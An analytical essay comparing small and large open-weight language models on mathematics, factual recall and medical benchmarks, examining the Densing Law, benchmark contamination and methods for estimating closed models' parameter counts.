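These newest results provide almost no evidence about small models. Dekoninck and colleagues discuss only one, Qwen3.5-2B, which they trained on a larger Qwen model's answers to research problems from a set of almost 6,000. It gained 2.8 points on final answers and 10.6 on a true-or-false version of the false-claims test. No one has yet tested whether a model like VibeThinker-3B could keep up with large open-weight models on research problems.

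### Training for the style of the test

A model can also do well on a new contest because its developers prepared it for that kind of contest. This is not cheating, and the problems can still be new to the model, but its score will be a poor guide to how well it does other mathematics.

OpenThinker2 seems to be an example. In retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, it beat the first OpenThinker by 22.5 points on AIME 2024 and 15.0 on AIME 2025. But on three benchmarks its developers had not included in their announcement, it scored lower, by 6.7 points on MATH-500, 4.0 on Minerva and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. A test with familiar problems in an unfamiliar format can therefore reveal weaknesses that a new AIME can't.

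Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because their problems are secret. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models were about 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on eight private benchmarks, and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. Together, these benchmarks cover much more than mathematics. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model reaching it. The estimates are based on only about 110 such pairs of models, and some of the scores come from the developers.

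When an open-weight model scores lower on private benchmarks than on public ones, the obvious explanation is that its developers trained on the public test problems or very similar ones. However, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private problems secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score. The scores may also differ because private and public benchmarks test different skills.

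New public problems may be nearly as good as private ones for testing models. Across 28 models, Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between scores on their final-answer test and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which is private. They put Kimi K3.1 Pro four to six months behind the best closed models, the same gap as on public benchmarks.

The comparison is weak evidence about parameter count. The first open-weight model to reach a new score is usually one of the largest, so the gap is mostly between large open-weight models and closed models of unknown size. If public tests inflate the scores of a 3B model and a 671B model equally, the relationship between size and accuracy among open-weight models stays the same. Small models' scores might be inflated more, because developers tend to specialise small models more narrowly, but testing that would require scores on private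 tests for open-weight models of many sizes.

### Outside evidence on VibeThinker-3B

As Sebastian Raschka notes, VibeThinker-3B's benchmark scores come from its own developer. I know of no independent replication as of early December 2026, almost six months after the release.

Xu and colleagues tried to keep test problems out of the training data by searching for shared sequences of words, which catches direct copies but can miss reworded or translated problems. The model was released on June 15, 2026, four months after AIME 2026, the newest exam used to test it, so the release date alone doesn't rule out contamination even on that exam. Its teacher models may also have been trained on test problems and could then have passed on the solutions in different words.

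The best evidence in the model's favour comes from programming. Xu and colleagues tested it on eight contests that the website LeetCode held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. Each contest has four problems, and the model made four separate attempts at each problem in Python. An attempt counted only if the program passed all of the hidden tests the first time. The model passed on 123 of 128 attempts, or 96.1%. GPT-5.2 passed on 122, Kimi K2.5 on 116, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 115 and GLM-5 on 98.

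These problems were new, and hidden tests are hard to pass by luck. But there were only 32 problems, which gives a standard error of up to 3.4 points, so the result does not distinguish VibeThinker-3B from GPT-5.2, or even clearly from Kimi K2.5. Four of its five failures came in a single contest, where seven other models also passed exactly 12 of 16, probably because all eight failed the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 111, which suggests that the test favours models specialised in short, self-contained problems. The last contest took place two weeks before the model's release, so outsiders can't confirm that its training had finished by then.

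The result makes it unlikely that VibeThinker-3B's abilities are mostly memorised, but it does not confirm that the model matches DeepSeek V3.2 in mathematics. Because the weights are public and have not changed since June, anyone could test that on a contest held since then. Ten attempts at each of 30 problems would require only 300 answers. Running DeepSeek V3.2 on the same problems, with the same marking and generous length limits for both models, would also remove the differences in set-up that make the present comparison hard to judge.

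## How fast does the size needed for a given score fall?

The best-known estimate is that the parameter count needed for a given benchmark score halves about every 3.3 months, which would cut it to about a twelfth in a year. In pairs of models from 2024 to 2026 with matching scores, the parameter count fell at roughly that rate or faster. But the estimate covers only the best base models, and it counts the effect of longer training as a gain in what each parameter can do.

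### How the Densing Law measures a model

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced capability density, a model's effective size divided by its actual parameter count. Effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score. They linked size to loss and loss to accuracy, then worked backwards from a model's accuracy to its effective size.

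They began by training six small reference models, from 0.005B to 0.8B parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured the loss on benchmark answers instead of general text, so it reflects how much probability a model gives to the correct working and final answer once it has read the question. GPT-4o wrote the working. The fitted formula has the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, but without the constant E:

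L = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

Most of these models are too small to do better than guessing on the benchmarks, so they can't show how accuracy depends on loss. For that step, the researchers used well-trained MiniCPM-3 models, from 0.5B to tens of billions of parameters, and copies saved during their training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

S = d + c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l)))

S is the accuracy, d is the score at very high loss (roughly the chance rate), and c + d is the ceiling. The curve's midpoint is at loss l. The constant γ sets the steepness and is negative, because accuracy falls as loss rises. A curve fitted to models below 4B parameters predicted the accuracy of two much larger models well.

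The last step inverts both formulas. The second gives the loss, L̂, that corresponds to a model's score, and the first gives the size at which a reference model would have that loss. Since loss also depends on training data, the researchers fixed the reference model's data at D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

effective size = ((L̂ − bD₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

density ρ = effective size / N

A 4B model that scores as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3, about what MiniCPM-3-4B reached in 2024. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1. At a density of 0.1, a 65B model scores the same as a 6.5B reference model.

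### The fitted trend

Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open-weight base models from their scores on MATH, MMLU, a set of reasoning tasks (BBH) and two programming tests (HumanEval and MBPP). They then fitted a line to the highest density at each date:

ln(ρ_max) = At + B

Here t is the number of days since the release of the first Llama, and A is about 0.007. Density doubles whenever At grows by ln 2, which takes 0.693/0.007 = 99 days, or about 3.3 months. Elsewhere the paper gives A as 0.0073, which makes the doubling time 95 days.

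If density doubled every 3.3 months, it would grow about 12-fold in a year. A score that needed 70B parameters would then need fewer than 6B.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or a factor of about 11 a year. Adding newer models therefore hardly changed the rate.

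### What open-weight models achieved in 2025 and 2026

A simple test of the law is to find a small model that matches an older, larger one, then compare the reduction in size with the law's prediction for the time between them. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists older models' scores on version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' general index, which the firm also appears to have used to score Qwen3.5. The Gemma 4 comparison uses the firm's newer Progress Index, and the DeepSeek-R1 comparison uses AIME 2025. All sizes are total parameter counts.

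| Larger model | Smaller, later model | Test | Scores | Months apart | Size reduction | Law's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | General index | 10 and 9 | 22.5 | 88× | 113× |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen3.5-2B | General index | 16 and 16 | 17.5 | 36× | 39× |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | General index | 33 and 32 | 7 | 13× | 4× |
| Gemma 4 31B | K2 Horizon 7B | Progress Index | 254 and 263 | Under 8 | 4× | Up to 5× |
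| DeepSeek-R1 | VibeThinker-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 70.0 and 74.4 | 10 | 447× | 8× |

The first two reductions are close to the predictions, but the agreement is partly luck. The law compares the densest models at two dates, but very large models are seldom the densest of their time, and starting from a less dense model makes the reduction look bigger. The Qwen3.5 models can also write long reasoning, which the two older models were not trained to do, so some of the gain comes from test-time compute.

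The result of the third comparison depends on how size is measured. If size is measured as the geometric mean of total and active parameters, GPT-OSS-120B counts as a 24B model, and the reduction in size is less than threefold, somewhat smaller than predicted.

On contest mathematics, the model size needed for a given score has fallen far more than the law predicts, even if DeepSeek-R1 counts as a 37B model. VibeThinker-1.5B's score comes from specialised post-training, which the law does not account for. The law therefore poorly predicts how small a model can be and still do well on AIME.

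Models released at the same time can also differ greatly in density. In April 2026, the dense Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on the general index, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284B total parameters, scored 47. They came out two days apart, but the law would predict a size difference that large only after 11 months of progress. A comparison starting from the DeepSeek model would therefore suggest much faster progress than one starting from the Qwen model.

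The size gap was even wider in August. The developer Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the 27B model was one point behind both GLM-5.2, which has 753B parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7T. An earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 52 in April, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the index did not change in between, a model about 60 times smaller matched that score within four months.

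The large models are further ahead on the Progress Index than in the August results. Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8 27B 303. Its comparison of models above 150B, *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, lists 323 for GLM-5.3 (753B parameters) and 341 for Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8T). Qwen3.8 27B trails Kimi by 38 points, almost as many as the 41 it gains from its highest reasoning setting. The lead has grown partly because the large models are newer and perhaps partly because the mix of tests is different, so the August near-tie may not hold for general ability.

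### How solid is the trend?

The law is based on record densities, so it describes the best model at each date, not the typical one. Records can only rise, so a line through them will usually fit well, and the reported R² of about 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Even without progress, records also rise as more models come out. The best of 30 models will, on average, be about half a standard deviation above the best of ten. This effect can explain only a small part of the trend, since the highest density rose at least thirtyfold in about 16 months.

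More training data explains much more of the fall in size. The first Llama models trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better data. The reference model always gets 1 trillion tokens, so any model trained on more looks denser. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens the same loss as an 82B model trained on 1 trillion, so the 8B model would have a density of about 10 without any improvement in method. This calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because the formula's constants come from a different training recipe and the densest models in the 2024 sample only reached about 3.

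Fixing the reference models' training data at 1 trillion tokens also limits what the method can measure. Even an infinitely large reference model would have a loss of bD₀^(−β) because of its limited data. As a model's estimated loss approaches that value, its effective size grows without limit, and a small difference in score becomes a very large difference in density. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an 8B model with enough training data would have a loss below that value. A similar problem arises near the top of the S-shaped curve, where a benchmark is saturated.

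The largest reference model has 0.8B parameters, so any effective size above that is an extrapolation, often by a factor of ten or more. An error in the constant a multiplies every density by the same number and leaves the growth rate unchanged, but an error in α changes the rate. If α were 10% lower, the logarithm of effective size would grow about 11% faster, and so would the logarithm of density among models of similar size.

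Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models. The researchers trained the reference models on the same text as MiniCPM-3-4B. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition, but MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3. Longer training or an error in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

The growth rate also depends on the tests and the period. On MMLU alone, A was 0.0048 before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and 0.0073 afterwards, so the doubling time fell from 144 days to 95. The paper gives no separate rate for MATH. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found no improvement over time in factual recall at a fixed size, so the trend does not extend to every ability.

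Contamination could inflate the trend if it has worsened over time. Xiao and colleagues mostly used scores from developers' own reports, and they acknowledge that many base models are now pretrained partly on instruction data, some of which may resemble the tests. On the IMO-AnswerBench line, doubling a model's size adds about 4 points, so a score inflated by only 4 points on a similar test would look like three months of progress.

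### Why compression lowers density but distilled reasoning raises it

Xiao and colleagues found that shrinking a model, for example by pruning the weights that seem least important, usually lowers its density. Cutting an 8B model to 4B raises its density only if its effective size falls by less than half.

The researchers compared three small Llama models with Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta and others had pruned and distilled to make them. They also compared the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models with their 27B teacher. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it was compared with. The researchers suspect that the other small models did not get enough training after compression.

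DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models started from base models that were already fully trained at their final size, so their success does not contradict this. Because their parameter counts did not change, any rise in score raised their density. In scores collected by Epoch AI, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 32B scores 47% on GPQA Diamond and 26 on an earlier version of the general index. The DeepSeek-R1 distilled model of the same size scores 62% and 41.

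DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 samples, which included plenty of problems of the kind in the test. So whether distillation raises density seems to depend on how much further training the student model gets and how closely that training matches the test.

Longer answers account for part of the gain. Density counts only parameters, so writing ten times as many tokens doesn't lower a model's density. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a future version should compare the computation used per answer instead. They left post-trained models out of the law because differences in fine-tuning data would make the base models harder to compare. VibeThinker-3B's effective size on the IMO-AnswerBench line can't be compared with the Densing trend because the two use different references.

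### How long do frontier scores take to reach a home computer?

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind. The size limit was 28B parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40B for the newer RTX 5090, with each weight compressed to about four bits. Epoch AI fitted a line to the top scores over time in each group and measured the average distance between the lines in months, a method that uses no reference models.

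| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

The lag is longest on the measure based on users' preferences instead of fixed questions. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The first three measures are not independent, since the general index includes the other two tests.

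Epoch AI's list of its research, *Open-weight models*, included no newer measurement for consumer hardware in late November 2026. But the lag may not have changed much, since Artificial Analysis described models under 32B as reaching the level of GPT-5 in early 2026, roughly six to eight months after its release. Epoch AI found, using a different index, that open-weight models with no size limit trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months in 2026.

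These lags do not give a rate of shrinkage, because the sizes of most frontier models are secret. Under the Densing Law, the size needed for a given score would fall 3.8-fold over a lag of 6.3 months, so a 40B model would match an earlier one of about 150B. Over a lag of 12.4 months, it would fall 13.5-fold, and the 40B model would match one of about 540B. If the frontier models were larger than these estimates, the size needed for their scores fell faster than the law predicts.

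Better hardware and compression also shorten the lag. Moving from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised the size limit by over 40% without any change in the models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory, that fits the model's 284B parameters into 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. The model's score of 47 is for the uncompressed version, and the compressed one probably does slightly worse.

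### Why training compute gives a different rate

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. This measures progress in algorithms and data, not model size.

To compare models that took different tests, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then related capability to training compute F:

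C = k ln(F) + b

The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. Across three generations of Llama models, k averaged 0.168, and among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain because k differs between the three Llama generations. The first two give reductions of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also dropped distilled models, because a student model's training compute doesn't include its teacher's. The estimate therefore leaves out distillation, the method used to make most of the small models that match large ones on mathematics.

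Size and training compute can change separately. An 80B dense model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as an 8B model trained on 15 trillion. If both models got the same score, the size needed for that score would have fallen tenfold, while the compute needed would have stayed about the same.

A rough conversion is possible with one more number. Epoch AI's list reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. For a dense model with r training tokens per parameter, compute is about 6N²r, so

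N ≈ √(compute / 6r)

If the compute needed falls sixfold in a year while r grows 3.1-fold, N falls by a factor of √(6 × 3.1), or about 4.3. At that rate, N halves every 5.7 months, compared with every 3.3 months in the Densing Law. With Ho and colleagues' full range, the yearly reduction in N could be from 1.8-fold to 12-fold, and the Densing Law's rate is at the very top of that range.

The 4.3-fold figure may be too low, because it uses the average growth of r across all open-weight models. When a small new model matches a large old one, r often rises much more, since developers now train small models on many trillions of tokens.

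## Where does size still matter?

Size matters most for recalling obscure facts. Parameter count accounts for about 91% of the variation in open-weight models' scores on a test of such facts, compared with 71% on olympiad problems. Models of a given size have hardly improved on the fact test since 2023. Small models also trail larger ones on medical questions and some of the hardest reasoning tests, but there the effect of size is harder to separate from the effect of training.

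### Why facts take up space

A procedure can be much shorter than the list of problems it solves. The rules for long multiplication fit on a page and give the product of any two numbers, while a table of all the products would be infinite. No rule produces the year a small museum opened, so a model that didn't store the year during training has to guess.

Information theory sets a minimum on that storage. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂(n) bits, so if a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits. A model can reduce this slightly by learning which years are more common, but it has to store the remaining bits.

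Li cites two estimates of how much a model can store: about 2 bits per parameter, from a study of models trained on invented facts, and about 3.6 bits, from a study of how much GPT-style models memorise. MoE models may store less. The study with invented facts put them at only 1.4 bits, according to *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026). The table assumes 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It allows 50 bits per fact because a model has to store which museum a year belongs to as well as the year.

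| | 3B model | 1,000B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 6 billion bits (0.75 GB) | 2 trillion bits (250 GB) |
| Capacity at 4 bits per parameter | 12 billion bits (1.5 GB) | 4 trillion bits (500 GB) |
| Facts of 50 bits each | 120–240 million | 40–80 billion |

These are upper limits, because the weights also have to store grammar and skills, and a model learns a fact reliably only if the fact appears often enough in training. Li also cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about 1,000B parameters and 100 passes through the data.

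Contest mathematics needs far less room. If a contestant knew 10,000 theorems and techniques in total, and each took 1,000 bits to store, together they would fill less than 0.2% of a 3B model's capacity. These numbers are invented, but the model would still have plenty of space if they were too low by a factor of ten or more.

### A test of obscure facts

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* asks 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning. GPT-5 wrote 401. Another 557 come from Wikidata, and many of these ask when an institution was founded. A further 345 each name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The remaining 97 fill gaps in the easier tiers.

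Li tested the questions on six landmark models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro, and sorted them into seven tiers of 200. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong. A later check removed 89 more, mostly because two people or places shared a name, leaving 1,311 questions.

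A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers. Li tested 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line. With N in billions, and an intercept that follows from Li's published size estimates, it is

score ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

The line gives a score of about 32% for a 3B model and 72% for a 1,000B model. R² is 0.91.

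The line is straight partly because of how the scale is constructed. Each of the five open-weight landmarks is roughly 4 to 15 times larger than the one before, and every tier counts equally, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor should add a similar number of points anywhere on the scale. But this doesn't explain why models from 19 developers, with different training data, lie so close to the line.

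Among the 41 MoE models, total parameters predict recall better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, including those idle for most tokens. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the gap looks larger than it is because most of the active counts lie between 10B and 40B. In the first version of Li's data, estimates of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

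Li repeated the analysis with scores developers had published on four other benchmarks. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column shows how much scores rose each month at a fixed size.

| Benchmark | Models | R² with log size | R² of Li's test, same models | Points per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.03 |
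| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | +1.99 |

Size explains less of the variation in scores on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning, and scores on those benchmarks rise faster at a fixed size. This ordering of benchmarks is uncertain because only ten models have SimpleQA scores. By Fisher's method, the 95% interval for SimpleQA's R² is 0.64 to 0.98, which overlaps with the interval for MMLU (0.47 to 0.85) and slightly with that for GPQA Diamond (0.24 to 0.74). The comparison between GPQA Diamond and Li's own test is more certain because both use the same 30 models.

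### Has recall improved at a fixed size?

If facts need storage, better training should do little to reduce the size needed for a given level of recall. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by adding the release date to the regression:

score = a + b log₁₀(N) + c × months

Here the score runs from 0 to 1, and b is 0.149. Under the Densing Law, the size needed for a given score halves every 3.5 months, so 3.5 months of progress would raise the score as much as doubling the size, and c would be b × log₁₀(2)/3.5. Li calculates this as +0.0129 a month, or about 15 points a year. The measured value of c is +0.0013 a month, less than 2 points a year, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033.

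Slow progress is still possible. At +0.0013 a month, the size needed for a given level of recall would halve in just under three years. Even at the top of the interval, halving would take about 14 months, far longer than 3.5 months.

Sturb and LawrenceC, who criticise much else in the paper, could not overturn this result. Using the first version of the data, they allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the landmark models, and changed the scoring. The monthly change stayed close to zero every time.

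More refusals in newer models are unlikely to explain the flat trend. Refusals could hide an improvement, since a model that declines to answer gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly. But the first version of the test subtracted marks for wrong answers, which favours models that decline instead of answering wrongly, and on that version the trend was slightly negative.

Li overstates the finding by calling it a falsification of the Densing Law, which was about benchmarks of general ability and the best models of their time, while Li's regression describes average factual recall. The flat trend also doesn't prove that models have run out of room for facts, since developers may have preferred code and mathematics to text about minor museums. But training data per parameter grew several-fold a year over this period, so many rare facts probably appeared more often in training.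 If models had much room to spare, their recall would probably have improved somewhat.

Long reasoning doesn't make up for missing facts either, though it can help a model retrieve facts it has stored only weakly. Across 30 comparisons of a model with and without long reasoning, reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.3 points. The gain was largest on the middle tiers and disappeared on the hardest one.

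### Estimating the size of closed models

Because recall follows size so closely, Li also runs the formula backwards to estimate the sizes that developers keep secret:

N = 10^((score − 24.2) / 15.9)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. Each extra point of score raises the estimate by 16%, so an error of a few points changes it substantially. Li's 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 either way, or 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5. When Li left out each open-weight model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. Among the worst were estimates of about 490B for a 70B Nemotron model and about 18B for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109B.

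Refusals affect these size estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 without long reasoning is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, probably because the newer model declines more questions, not because it is smaller. Li treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

The scoring rule makes an even bigger difference. The first version deducted a mark for each wrong answer but didn't let any tier score below zero. The paper said there was no such floor, but Sturb and LawrenceC found it in the code. The floor raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and so made the line flatter and the estimates for large models higher. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 to 1.5 trillion parameters.

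Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and that one choice of questions and scoring would put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 163 trillion parameters. The 4.7 trillion figure comes from the revised version, which drops the penalty. The reported interval accounts for the scatter around the line but not for the choice of scoring rule, so the real uncertainty is wider than a factor of three.

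*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) uses a different method. It tests whether models can give the next word after fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Nearly every large training set includes these texts, so differences in accuracy should come mainly from differences in capacity. For each text, the test uses 100 fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens.

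Nikolić combined the results into a single index, z, which captures as much of the variation between models as one number can, and fitted

N = 41.2 × e^(0.62z)

R² was 0.95 across 19 dense models from 8B to 405B. When each model was left out in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two. The fit is tighter than Li's, but it covers a narrower range of sizes, and several of the models are closely related, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

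For MoE models the method gives only a lower bound. Nikolić sets this bound at half of the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats, whichever is higher. The bound was correct for all 16 open-weight MoE models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The typical MoE model recited these texts about as well as a dense model with 43% of its total parameters, which fits the lower estimate of bits per parameter for MoE models.

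| Closed model | Li's 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 503B–5.1T | 433B |
| GPT-4.1 | 677B–6.9T | 111B |
| GPT-5.4 | 334B–3.4T | 111B |

The bounds don't contradict Li's intervals, but they give them little support, and the fit is somewhat poor for GPT-4.1. Nikolić's formula gives an unadjusted estimate of 122B parameters for that model. If the formula underestimated GPT-4.1 by the same factor as the open-weight model it underestimated most, GPT-4.1 would have about 620B parameters, still slightly below Li's range.

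Nikolić's method would underestimate the size of a model that had been heavily fine-tuned or trained not to recite books. Its comparison with dense models also can't produce a bound above 405B parameters, because no larger dense model was available. Neither method is accurate enough to add closed models to a plot of mathematics accuracy against size.

### The Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain VibeThinker-3B's uneven results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, verifiable reasoning is "parameter-dense" because search, error correction and combining steps can fit into a compact core that serves many problems. Open-domain knowledge is "parameter-expansive" because it has to cover a great many separate facts and rare cases.

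Li's results are better evidence for the second half of the hypothesis than those in the VibeThinker report. The report's only knowledge test is GPQA Diamond, on which VibeThinker-3B trails both DeepSeek V3.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The 14B Phi-4-reasoning-plus scores 81.9, within a point of DeepSeek V3.2. A 14B model would be unlikely to come so close to a 671B one if GPQA Diamond mainly measured how many facts a model can store. VibeThinker-3B also started from a programming base model, which may have learned less science than a general one.

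In Li's data, GPQA Diamond behaves mostly like a reasoning test, since scores rose by 2 points a month at a fixed model size. Part of that rise probably reflects the spread of reasoning tuning over the same period. Missing knowledge probably matters too, since claim-level voting helped VibeThinker-3B much less on GPQA Diamond than on school and university contests. The test probably requires both reasoning and standard graduate-level science, which a well-trained model with 4B to 14B parameters can store. The four answer options also help a model recognise answers it could not have recalled.

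The first half of the hypothesis fits the contest scores but fits harder tests less well. On OJBench, a set of difficult programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, VibeThinker-3B scores 38.6, DeepSeek V3.2 48.4 and GLM-5 55.0. These problems test verifiable reasoning, so under the hypothesis the gap should be small. Perhaps 3B parameters are too few for the whole core, or perhaps the hardest problems need a wider knowledge of algorithms. But VibeThinker-3B beats the 235B Qwen3 thinking model, which scores 32.5, so training matters here too.

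Xu and colleagues do not say how large the core has to be, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A sharper test would be to give Li's questions to both VibeThinker-3B and its base model. If both scored near the 32% that the line predicts for 3B, despite differing enormously in mathematical ability, that would be strong evidence that the two abilities depend on capacity differently.

### Medical questions

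Medicine is a useful test because many questions need both facts and reasoning. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on 3,076 questions. The larger models led by 8.7 points on average. The lead was 10.8 points on MedMCQA, where questions ask for single facts, but only 1.3 on PubMedQA, where they ask whether a study's abstract supports a given claim.

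This looks like the split between facts and reasoning, but the pairs are not well matched. Two of the larger models have undisclosed sizes, and the "smaller" DeepSeek model has 284B parameters. Replacing the two undisclosed models with open-weight ones lowers the average lead to 7.2 points. Three open-weight pairs are closer matches, because the two models in each came out together or within about a month of each other. These are the larger model's leads in points:

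| Pair | MedMCQA (single facts) | PubMedQA (abstracts) | MedQA (clinical cases) | MedBullets (harder cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B and 27B | 6.7 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 6.7 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B and 35B-A3B | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The larger model's lead is small on PubMedQA in all three pairs, as expected when the question supplies most of the information. The lead is largest on the harder clinical cases rather than on questions about single facts. In log-odds, which adjust for accuracy being capped at 100%, MedGemma and GPT-OSS also gain more from size on MedQA than on MedMCQA. Diagnosing a patient means recalling several facts and weighing them together, so a model that is slightly worse at each step can end up much worse overall.

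Multiple-choice questions also understate the gap between larger and smaller models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from three of the four benchmarks, the larger models' lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, with an increase in all six pairs. GPQA Diamond may understate the gap too.

Still, models of similar size can differ by more than that. Qwen3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%. The Llama model is about 20 months older and lacks the Qwen model's reasoning training. A hospital that must run a small model on its own computers would lose more accuracy by choosing the wrong small model than by not using the large one.

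### Where small models stand now

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5-27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort on its general index. But on AA-Omniscience, a factual test that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, Qwen3.5-27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Gemma 4 31B scored −45.

Size explains only part of the difference in AA-Omniscience scores. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored −30, 12 points higher than the 27B version, which is almost 15 times smaller. Kimi K2.5 is only 2.5 times larger than the 397B model, but it scored −11 in Artificial Analysis' tests, and the firm highlighted its low rate of made-up answers. A model can raise its score by declining to answer instead of guessing, so AA-Omniscience measures stored knowledge less directly than Li's test.

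On agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps using tools, the small models did better. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55 on the firm's agentic index, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort, and Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of a set of hard command-line tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at low effort. These results show how quickly small models have improved at agentic work, but they don't show that size is irrelevant to it, because GPT-5 was about eight months old by then and its size is secret. The larger Inkling model's lead on banking tasks, despite its older training recipe, suggests that size still helps.

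The gap is wider on Humanity's Last Exam. Three open-weight models with at least a trillion parameters scored 34–36% in late April, according to Artificial Analysis, and Gemma 4 31B scored 23%. The exam mixes difficult reasoning with specialised knowledge, so the smaller model's lower score could come from weaker reasoning, less knowledge or both. On olympiad problems, which need much less knowledge, GLM-5's lead over VibeThinker-3B is about two standard errors, so it is probably real but could be small.

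General indexes put the best small models fairly close to the largest open-weight ones. These are the scores from April, all on the same version of the index:

| Model | Total parameters | General index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 45 |
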